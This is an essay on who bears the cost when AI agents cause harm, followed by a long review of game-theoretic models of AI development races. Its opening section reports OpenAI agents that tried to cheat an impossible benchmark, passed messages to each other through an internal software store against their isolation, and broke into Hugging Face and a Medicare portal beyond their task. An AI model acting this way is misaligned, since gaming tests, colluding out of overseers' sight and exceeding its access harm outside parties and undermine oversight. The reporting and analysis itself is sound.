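Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of who bears the loss when a developer's systems do serious things it never intended. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what the agents did.

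On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a software store inside OpenAI. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. They could already produce the right answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they attacked mainly to find out how it worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built such a check.

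METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

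The damage to Hugging Face seems to have been modest. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI had found four other breached services by 28 July. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes how the agents got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI suffered a little too. Its technical report mentions an outage in early July, after agents had compromised the same software store.

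OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

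### The breach of the Medicare portal

An earlier incident took much longer to come out. On 19 June an OpenAI agent given the harmless task of researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to trace what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

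OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Australia's prime minister as saying that nobody believed "at this stage" that it had accessed personal information. But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems might also have been compromised. The direct harm fell on Australian officials, who had to confirm the weakness, repair it and investigate. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

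The two incidents were not isolated. *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement of 25 September that it had notified "dozens of third parties" whose security or services its models might have affected.

### What OpenAI has paid

OpenAI's best-documented cost is its own investigation, which the company said used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, asked three experts to value this computing time, and their estimates ranged from $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. Even $15 million is less than three hours of the company's revenue.

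Slower research probably cost OpenAI more. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training and that its largest planned runs were still on hold afterwards. New safeguards also increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. This is some evidence that a developer will accept costs after a scare. However, OpenAI said the safeguards were not a direct response to the Hugging Face incident specifically. It had also rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy committed it to pausing at that point. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate such slowdowns across companies and countries. These tools would be less necessary if each developer's own losses were enough to make it slow down.

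Hugging Face, the main victim, has asked OpenAI for compensation but has not gone to court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to cyber defence. On 27 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither. The break-in did not ruin Hugging Face. By September, Nvidia had agreed to buy it for $13 billion, and Fortune (2026) noted that the hack had made the company better known.

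California's lawsuit could cost OpenAI much more. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for endangering and misleading the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is also asking for restitution and for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of these as one violation, the penalties would come to little more than $200,000, but they could be vastly larger if it counted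 every customer OpenAI had misled. Losing the profits and having to make the court-ordered changes are the greater threat, but nobody yet knows whether the state will win either.

Investors have continued to fund OpenAI. Ten days before California sued, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company had just received $11 billion. Its annualised revenue (a year's sales at the current pace) had reached $50 billion by the end of September, 77% more than a year earlier. Growth had picked up after the June launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

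Other figures are weaker. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* that OpenAI had sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's own projections. The incidents may have contributed, but investors also had reason to lower their offers after reports in early October put OpenAI's revenue well below the nearly $70 billion a year that Dina had mentioned. Customers who wanted a safer supplier also had no obvious alternative, since Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, found three cases of its own agents doing something similar.

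### From small losses to large ones

These incidents do not test the claim that an uncontrolled AI is worthless to its developer. OpenAI lost control of what its agents did for a few days, but it could still stop them, and it went on selling GPT-5.6 Sol, much as a polluting factory goes on selling its goods. OpenAI's small bill does not prove that it escaped its fair share, because the known harm to others was also small. Nobody has published a total for that harm, so we cannot calculate what share of it OpenAI has paid.

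Before victims can hold a developer responsible for harm, they must notice it and trace it to its source. Both took time in these incidents. Hugging Face noticed within days but didn't know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward. Australia learned of its breach only because OpenAI reported it. A developer that expects small failures to stay hidden has less reason to prevent them, and one that searches its own records and discloses what it finds may face lawsuits that a silent company avoids. This problem should shrink as the damage grows, since everyone would notice a continent-wide blackout and investigators would work hard to explain it.

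A developer's share of the loss may therefore rise with the size of a disaster and then fall again. A small breach may cost it almost nothing. A disaster on the scale of Boeing's two crashes would probably bring damages, cancelled contracts and new regulation, and a company as large as OpenAI could be made to pay for much of it. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, the world may never see a mid-sized disaster, in which the developer survives and pays. In the largest disasters, the developer's share falls because a company can't lose more than it is worth. OpenAI's entire $1.25 trillion valuation equals about 1.3% of the $99 trillion of harm in the example. Victims could collect far less, because a company that had just caused such a disaster would no longer be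 worth $1.25 trillion.

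## When the fear of shared ruin stops a race

Suppose two developers must decide at the same time whether to build an AI, and losing control of either one's AI would ruin every developer. The fear of losing everything may not be enough to make them hold back, because a developer that holds back while the other builds may be ruined anyway, or may survive but be under its rival's power.

Grace compares three versions of this choice. In all of them, building costs 1 and each side owns things worth 10. In the "arms race", a side that builds alone takes everything the other owns, and if both build, neither can take anything. In the "suicide race", everything both sides own is destroyed if either builds. In the "safety-or-suicide race", if either side builds, there is a 50% chance of ruin for both, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply.

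| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one builds | builder 9, other −10 | builder −11, other −10 | builder −1, other −10 |
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |

The payoffs in the last column are averages, and building always subtracts 1. A lone builder is as likely to gain 10 as to lose 10, so its average payoff is −1. The side that held back loses 10, either to the disaster or to its rival. If both build, each has a 50% chance of losing 10, which is an average loss of 5, or 6 with the 1 for building.

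The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. The suicide race is a harmony game. Grace concludes that anyone who thinks misaligned AI means near-certain death has no reason to race just because others might build it. The safety-or-suicide race is a stag hunt, because each side wants to do whatever the other does.

### How the game changes as the danger rises

Grace notes that very low odds of ruin would turn her third game into the arms race and very high odds would turn it into the suicide race. She does not give the thresholds, but we can calculate them from her payoffs. Let q be the chance of ruin if anyone builds. A lone builder gets 10(1 − q) − 10q − 1, or 9 − 20q, which is above zero only if q is below 45%. A developer whose rival builds gets −10 by holding back and −10q − 1 by building too, so it does better to build if q is below 90%.

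The last column below shows how sure each side must be that the other will hold back before it does better by holding back too.

| Chance of ruin | Build alone | Hold back alone | Both build | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −10 | −2 | prisoner's dilemma | no amount is enough |
| 30% | 3 | −10 | −4 | prisoner's dilemma | no amount is enough |
| 50% | −1 | −10 | −6 | stag hunt | 80% |
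| 60% | −3 | −10 | −7 | stag hunt | 50% |
| 75% | −6 | −10 | −8.5 | stag hunt | 20% |
| 95% | −10 | −10 | −10.5 | harmony game | none |

This is a single-actor problem in the full sense only above 90%, where each developer holds back whatever its rival does. Between 45% and 90%, a developer's own loss is enough to stop it only if it trusts its rival. It needs a great deal of trust at 50% but only a little at 75%.

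Grace admits that she made up her numbers, and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If ruin counts as a loss of 90 instead of 10, the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt falls from 45% to 9%, but the boundary between the stag hunt and the harmony game stays at 90%. Once the other side is building, ruin is equally likely whether or not a developer joins in, so the developer weighs only the cost of building against the chance of being robbed. In this game, a worse catastrophe can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but not a stag hunt into a harmony game.

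### How high the chance of ruin must be

Some people think rivals could hold back only if the danger were enormous. The 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, quotes one of them, Hunter Ash. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superhuman AI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

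The post answers with a simple model. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, D the size of the loss from ruin, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, each gets 0. If only one builds, it faces the same gamble as a developer with no rivals, worth (1 − q)W − qD on average. So if one side holds back, the other does better to hold back too whenever q is above the break-even point, W/(W + D). Ash's 50% is right only if ruin is as bad as winning is good. If ruin is 9 times as bad, the break-even point is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The post describes the 9 as conservative and the 99 as plausible.

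The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, because a side can lose only if its rival builds, and in this model building too is then always better unless ruin is certain. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

How bad losing the race would be still affects how much trust the stag hunt requires. Suppose W is 10, D is 90 and q is 20%, twice the threshold. If the rival holds back, a developer gains 10 by holding back too. If the rival builds, joining in raises the developer's chance of being first from zero to one half. That is worth 8 if losing the race would mean a loss of 10, and 24 if it would mean a loss of 50. So for holding back to be the better choice, the developer must be at least 44% sure that its rival will hold back in the first case, and 71% sure in the second. A state that dreads being dominated could easily keep racing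 in a game that the post correctly calls a stag hunt.

Losing might also do little harm, for example if the winner's AI cured diseases everywhere. According to the post, if losing is less bad than winning is good, and the risk is very low, both sides prefer a race to a pause. Game theorists call this "deadlock". If losing does no harm in the example above, deadlock holds whenever the chance of ruin is below about 5%, and an agreement to stop would make both developers worse off.

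### Whether another developer adds to the danger

The post assumes that the first superhuman AI to arrive can defeat or prevent any other, so only the winner's control over its AI matters. In reply to a reader, its author accepts that the result changes if a loser's AI can also cause ruin. Holding back can then be the only equilibrium over a range of risks.

To see why, suppose that each AI independently has a 20% chance of escaping control, and that either escape would ruin everybody. With W at 10 and D at 90, a developer that holds back while its rival builds has an expected payoff of −26, because it faces a 20% chance of ruin and otherwise loses the race. If it builds as well, the chance of ruin rises to 36% and its expected payoff falls to −32.4, so it does better to hold back. In general, holding back is the better reply to a rival that builds if q, each AI's chance of escape, is above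 W/D, which is about 11% here. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below 10%, a stag hunt in the narrow range between 10% and about 11%, and a harmony game above that.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds a similar contrast. He considers two parties that could each start an AI that designs its own successors. A party gains 1 by starting one, but this does expected damage r to both. If the damages add up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 0.5 and 1, and a harmony game when r is above 1. If instead such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which, then two are no more dangerous than one, and the game is a stag hunt when r is above 1.

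Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable material. If one of them lights candles anyway, the other can't save the house by abstaining, and may as well light some too. He finds it odd that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles, since lighting none seems the natural starting point. His best explanation is habit, because the neighbours may have burned tiny candles safely for years, and when the shop has only huge ones left, each still expects the other to light them. AI developers may likewise expect one another to continue because continuing used to be fairly safe.

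Conitzer suspects the truth is somewhere between his two extremes. If it is, we can't tell from the size of the disaster alone whether developers need an agreement. We also need to know how much danger one more developer adds when another is already building.

### RAND's model of two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models a race between two countries. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI, and it receives A while the other receives B. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win, but a country at the baseline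 pace has only a chance x, below one half, against one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers harm from misuse and war as well as loss of control.

If its rival stays at the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and costs it c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so that the gain from accelerating is 24. The payoffs then depend on c as follows:

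| | c = 15 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | accelerator 69, other 21 | accelerator 44, other −4 |
| Both accelerate | 45 each | 20 each |

With c at 15, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 40, neither wants to be the only one to accelerate, but if one does, the other gets 20 by following and −4 by staying careful. The difference is again 24, and it would be 24 for any value of c. A country whose rival accelerates suffers c whatever it does, so it may as well improve its chance of being first. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium in the RAND model however large the shared harm.

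The result depends on the assumption that one country's haste does all the damage. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two hasty countries were more dangerous than one. In the example, a second country would be better off staying at the baseline pace if its acceleration added more than 24 to the cost.

They also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until one develops AGI, and earn profits in the meantime. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. If AGI is likely to be many rounds away and both countries earn more in the meantime when neither accelerates, this threat can keep them both at the baseline pace even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. The threat weakens as AGI approaches because the countries have fewer profitable rounds left to lose.

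Acceleration is less persistent in a model where the leading developer controls the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, both racing and a safe pace are stable, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable.

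Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 40%, a year of racing by its rival lowers them by 30%, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the risk is constant once the leader passes the safe level, the boundaries under their formulas are annual risks of roughly 5% and 20%. Above 20%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because this delays the danger until the rival catches up. The leader's restraint therefore reduces the shared risk, whereas in the RAND model one country's care doesn't reduce the risk if its rival is hasty.

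All these models have just two players. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms race above a critical market size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### Leaders who badly want to win

The W/(W + D) threshold is low only if ruin is much worse than winning is good. A reader of the post on the prisoner's dilemma objected that this may not be true for a leader who hopes AI will greatly lengthen their own life. The threshold is 50% if such a leader values winning as much as they fear ruin, and 67% if they value it twice as much. The author replied that government leaders are not yet thinking about longer lives in these decisions, though the heads of AI companies very well might be. One of Charles Jones's assumptions leads to a one-in-seven limit, but that limit covers only the benefit of extra wealth,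 so it would not restrain a leader who hopes for a longer life or for power.

States may overestimate what they would gain by winning, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would let a country dominate the rest. Rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. And if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the winner might gain a large lead but would be more likely to lose control of the AI.

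Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the point with two sets of payoffs. People who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone to 3 and that of a mutual race to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races, so even a slight doubt about the rival would make it race. For mutual restraint to survive such doubts, racing alone must be clearly worse than mutual restraint. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and argue that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to do the same.

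### Leaders who disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list this among their model's limits. Disagreement about the risk can start a race even between two sides that want the same things. Suppose again that winning is worth 10 and ruin costs 90, so the threshold is 10%. One leader puts the chance of ruin at 5% and the other at 20%. The optimist expects to gain 5 by building alone and would build whatever the pessimist did. The pessimist would hold back if its rival were cautious, but builds because it knows the optimist will. Each side can then expect to lose 4.5 by the optimist's estimate, or 18 by the pessimist's.

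Better evidence could prevent this race by persuading the optimist that the risk is above 10%, but only if both sides are persuaded and each knows that the other is. The post on the prisoner's dilemma cites as a hopeful sign that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably "non-negligible". These statements do not show that all four put the risk above the threshold, and 10% is only just enough if ruin is 9 times as bad as winning is good.

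*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September Amodei called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support.

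A developer in a stag hunt would give Hassabis's answer and mean it, but so might a developer in a prisoner's dilemma, who would also like everyone to pause. That developer would then want to cheat, and would have no reason to admit it. So the answers are encouraging but weak evidence. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, each firm also suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If the firms trust each other's rationality too little, then in every equilibrium they race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational.

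### When one developer is ahead

A developer that is far behind has less to lose from a gamble, because it would probably lose the race anyway. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this with two states, each of which either races, at a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses may still win later. Let C be the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure that superhuman AI is possible, their formulas give these outcomes:

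| | Evenly matched | Frontrunner 90% likely to win if both do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | never | C from 1 to 3.7 |
| Both pause without needing trust | C above 8.9 | C above 3.7 |

In the unequal case, racing lifts the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33% if the frontrunner pauses. The frontrunner is likely to win anyway, so it has little reason to accept the extra risk of racing. When C is between 1 and 3.7, fear of ruin stops the frontrunner but not the laggard, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Persuading the frontrunner to be careful does not help in this range because it is already careful.

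Evenly matched states can agree on a stable pause once C passes 1.6, but they have to trust each other unless C reaches 8.9. When one state has a large lead, a pause requires C to pass 3.7, but above that level it doesn't depend on trust. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is still limited but growing, because governments and the public increasingly see AI as dangerous. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be built safely.

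*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that being behind pushes developers towards unsafe choices. In its game, unsafe work earns more in every round whatever the other player does. Two players who are always unsafe would earn 68 each if disaster never struck, compared with 59 each for two who are always safe, so unsafe work leaves them both worse off only when the total risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. The player in front has room to weigh that risk, but a player who is behind may never catch up by playing safe.

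## Why a loss that everyone shares may not deter

Fear of a disaster restrains a developer only if holding back would protect it. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous AI anyway, a developer that holds back gives up its chance of winning and still risks ruin, just as the neighbour in the duplex who gives up candles still risks a fire if the other keeps lighting them.

### Tan's model of a race to deploy

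*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) turns this reasoning into a model of preemption, or deploying early so that a rival does not deploy first. Two developers compete to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them (the leader) deploys before the other (the follower).

As before, W is the value of winning, q the chance of losing control and D the loss from ruin. Let k be the cost of deploying. If the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, the average payoffs are:

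- Leader: (1 − q)W − qD − k
- Follower: −qD

The expected loss from ruin, qD, appears in both roles' payoffs, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Leading is better by (1 − q)W − k, so the size of the disaster, D, doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of staying under control, the prize is 100, each side loses 400 in a disaster, and deploying costs 5. The developer that leads then has an expected payoff of 70 − 120 − 5, or −55, and the one that follows has −120. Each developer therefore deploys if it can, because losing 55 is better than losing 120, even though both would have 0 if neither deployed.

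| | Leading | Following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs both sides 400 | −55 | −120 | 65 |
| Disaster costs both sides 800 | −175 | −240 | 65 |
| Disaster costs only the leader 400 | −55 | 0 | −55 |

In Tan's model, the prize changes over time as the technology develops. A developer deploys once the prize exceeds 5/0.7, or about 7, because leading is then better than following. But deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 125/0.7, or about 179. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the disaster causes a loss of 800 instead of 400, the lower limit stays at about 7 and the upper limit rises to 350, so a worse disaster widens the range in which developers deploy at an expected loss.

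The result changes if the disaster falls on the leader alone, as in the last row of the table. The follower then gets 0, so neither developer deploys when the prize is 100, and each waits until it exceeds 179. A worse disaster now makes them wait longer. Tan sees the same logic in nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first avoids retaliation, so it has more reason to hold back when the war would be more destructive.

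The chance of ruin still matters somewhat in the shared case, because a developer must survive to collect the prize. But with these numbers, a developer would deploy even if it had only a 6% chance of keeping control. Tan therefore doubts that a warning shot would slow the race by itself. A plain-language account published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the risk of ruin as "a fixed condition of the game".

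Tan thinks the model explains why the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe. The speedup is weak evidence for the model, because both countries would also have sped up if they hadn't believed the warnings.

### The saviour premium

The example so far assumes that both developers are equally safe. Suppose instead that one developer puts its own chance of losing control at 30% and its rival's at 40%. Following now gives it −160, and the advantage of leading rises from 65 to 105. Tan calls the extra 40 the "saviour premium". The premium equals the loss from the disaster multiplied by the difference between the two risks, so a loss of 800 would make it 80. A developer therefore has more reason to hurry the more it fears a catastrophe and the less it trusts its rival.

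In this example, the premium exceeds the cost of deploying if the developer thinks it is more than 1.25 percentage points safer than its rival. The developer would then deploy first even if the AI earned it nothing.

Tan sees this motive in the leaders of three AI companies. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman has described American-led AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian versions. All three also had commercial reasons to make these claims, so it is hard to tell how much the premium affects what they do.

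A developer that reasons this way may be right. If a more dangerous rival is certain to deploy, everyone is better off when the safer developer deploys first, provided that its AI then stops the rival from deploying. But two developers can each believe that they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Hurrying also leaves a developer less time to reduce its own risk. If it rushes until that risk reaches 40%, it has lost the whole premium.

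Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a national version of this argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead over China so that it could use part of the lead to work on safety when it needed to. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China might attack before the United States finished. They also see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to make AI safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model of unequal states, a frontrunner with a large lead often does best by pausing. This gives Aschenbrenner some support, but a lead makes the world safer only if the frontrunner uses it for safety.

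### When teams choose how careful to be

An older model treats safety as a matter of degree. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and some maximum m, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team whose ability minus its safety level is highest builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

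A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams compete, all at safety level s, and none of them knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/m, where m is the maximum ability. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance when s = m/(en). With five teams, a maximum ability of 2 and full enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

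The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to more cases, all with a maximum ability of 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, information is also dangerous. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. If all the teams know each other's abilities, the strongest needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second, so it can be careful when its lead is wide but not when the race is close. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is only 0.3.

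There are exceptions. When cutting safety matters much more than ability and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to have full information than to know only about themselves. If teams know only their own abilities and ability matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut safety.

The size of the disaster matters in this model, unlike in Tan's. The scale always runs from 0 for disaster to 1 for success, so a worse disaster makes losing to a rival look less bad by comparison, which counts as lower enmity. Suppose losing is at first as bad as disaster, and the disaster then gets worse until losing lies halfway between disaster and success. Enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and with five teams that know nothing about their abilities, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

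In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, a team that takes more care makes a disaster less likely if it wins, whereas two equally safe developers in Tan's model choose only which of them goes first, which doesn't change the risk. However, Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team tries to build the AI, so their model cannot show whether teams would agree to stop.

### Whether the rival will surely deploy

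Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the possibility that neither developer deploys. He justifies this by saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which a developer assumes its opponent will accelerate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, a case they consider unrealistic. In 2025, they saw no race between governments to build AGI, because states were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving many leading models away.

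Rendall and colleagues still held this view in October 2026. They argue that neither the secrecy nor the technology controls resemble those of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They write that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the story.

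There is some evidence that China is racing. In 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. China's public behaviour also can't rule out a secret programme. And even if China isn't racing, an American company may reasonably expect its American competitors to keep going. Tan's assumption is therefore more convincing for companies than for the two governments. But a company that keeps releasing better models might still refuse to deploy one it thought had a 30% chance of ruining everybody.

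Tan himself describes a case in which the assumption fails. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from being able to deploy, the leading developer could stop worrying about preemption and wait until deployment was worth the risk. He expects this to change when one side gets close to deployment, because the other might then rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

### Whether waiting makes the rival safer

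A developer may also gain by waiting if its rival uses the extra time well. In Tan's model, doubling research time squares the chance of losing control, so a risk of 30% becomes 9%. If both developers waited that long, the leader would expect to gain 50 instead of losing 55.

Now suppose that just one developer steps back, and that its rival had been rushing only because it feared coming second. The rival takes twice as long and then deploys at a 9% risk. The developer that stepped back gets no prize, but its expected loss is 36, compared with 55 if it had deployed first. It does better to let its rival win whenever this would cut the rival's risk from 30% to below about 14%. This is the saviour premium in reverse, and a worse disaster again strengthens the effect, which now favours holding back.

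Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to expect extra time to help. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI systems before a more capable one replaces it, so they can do less safety work with it and on it. Slowing down would give them longer with each system, even though, as critics usually reply, it would also delay the safety research that needs advanced systems to study.

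If a rival would deploy on the same day regardless, a developer that holds back reduces the danger only when its own project would have added a further danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a series of games to risks that accumulate in this way, such as misuse and misalignment, and suggests that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

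### Whether the winner takes everything

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because the first AGI would dominate every field from business to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, because a country might be able to dominate a rival if its AI were fifteen steps ahead, but perhaps not if it were only one step ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

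These doubts weaken the model less than one might expect. Suppose the follower receives a quarter of the prize of 100 and the leader keeps the rest. Leading is still better than following, but by 30 instead of 65. A developer would prefer to follow only if the follower received more than 46% of the prize. If winning is instead worth less than people think, the prize would have to fall from 100 to below 7 before a developer preferred to follow.

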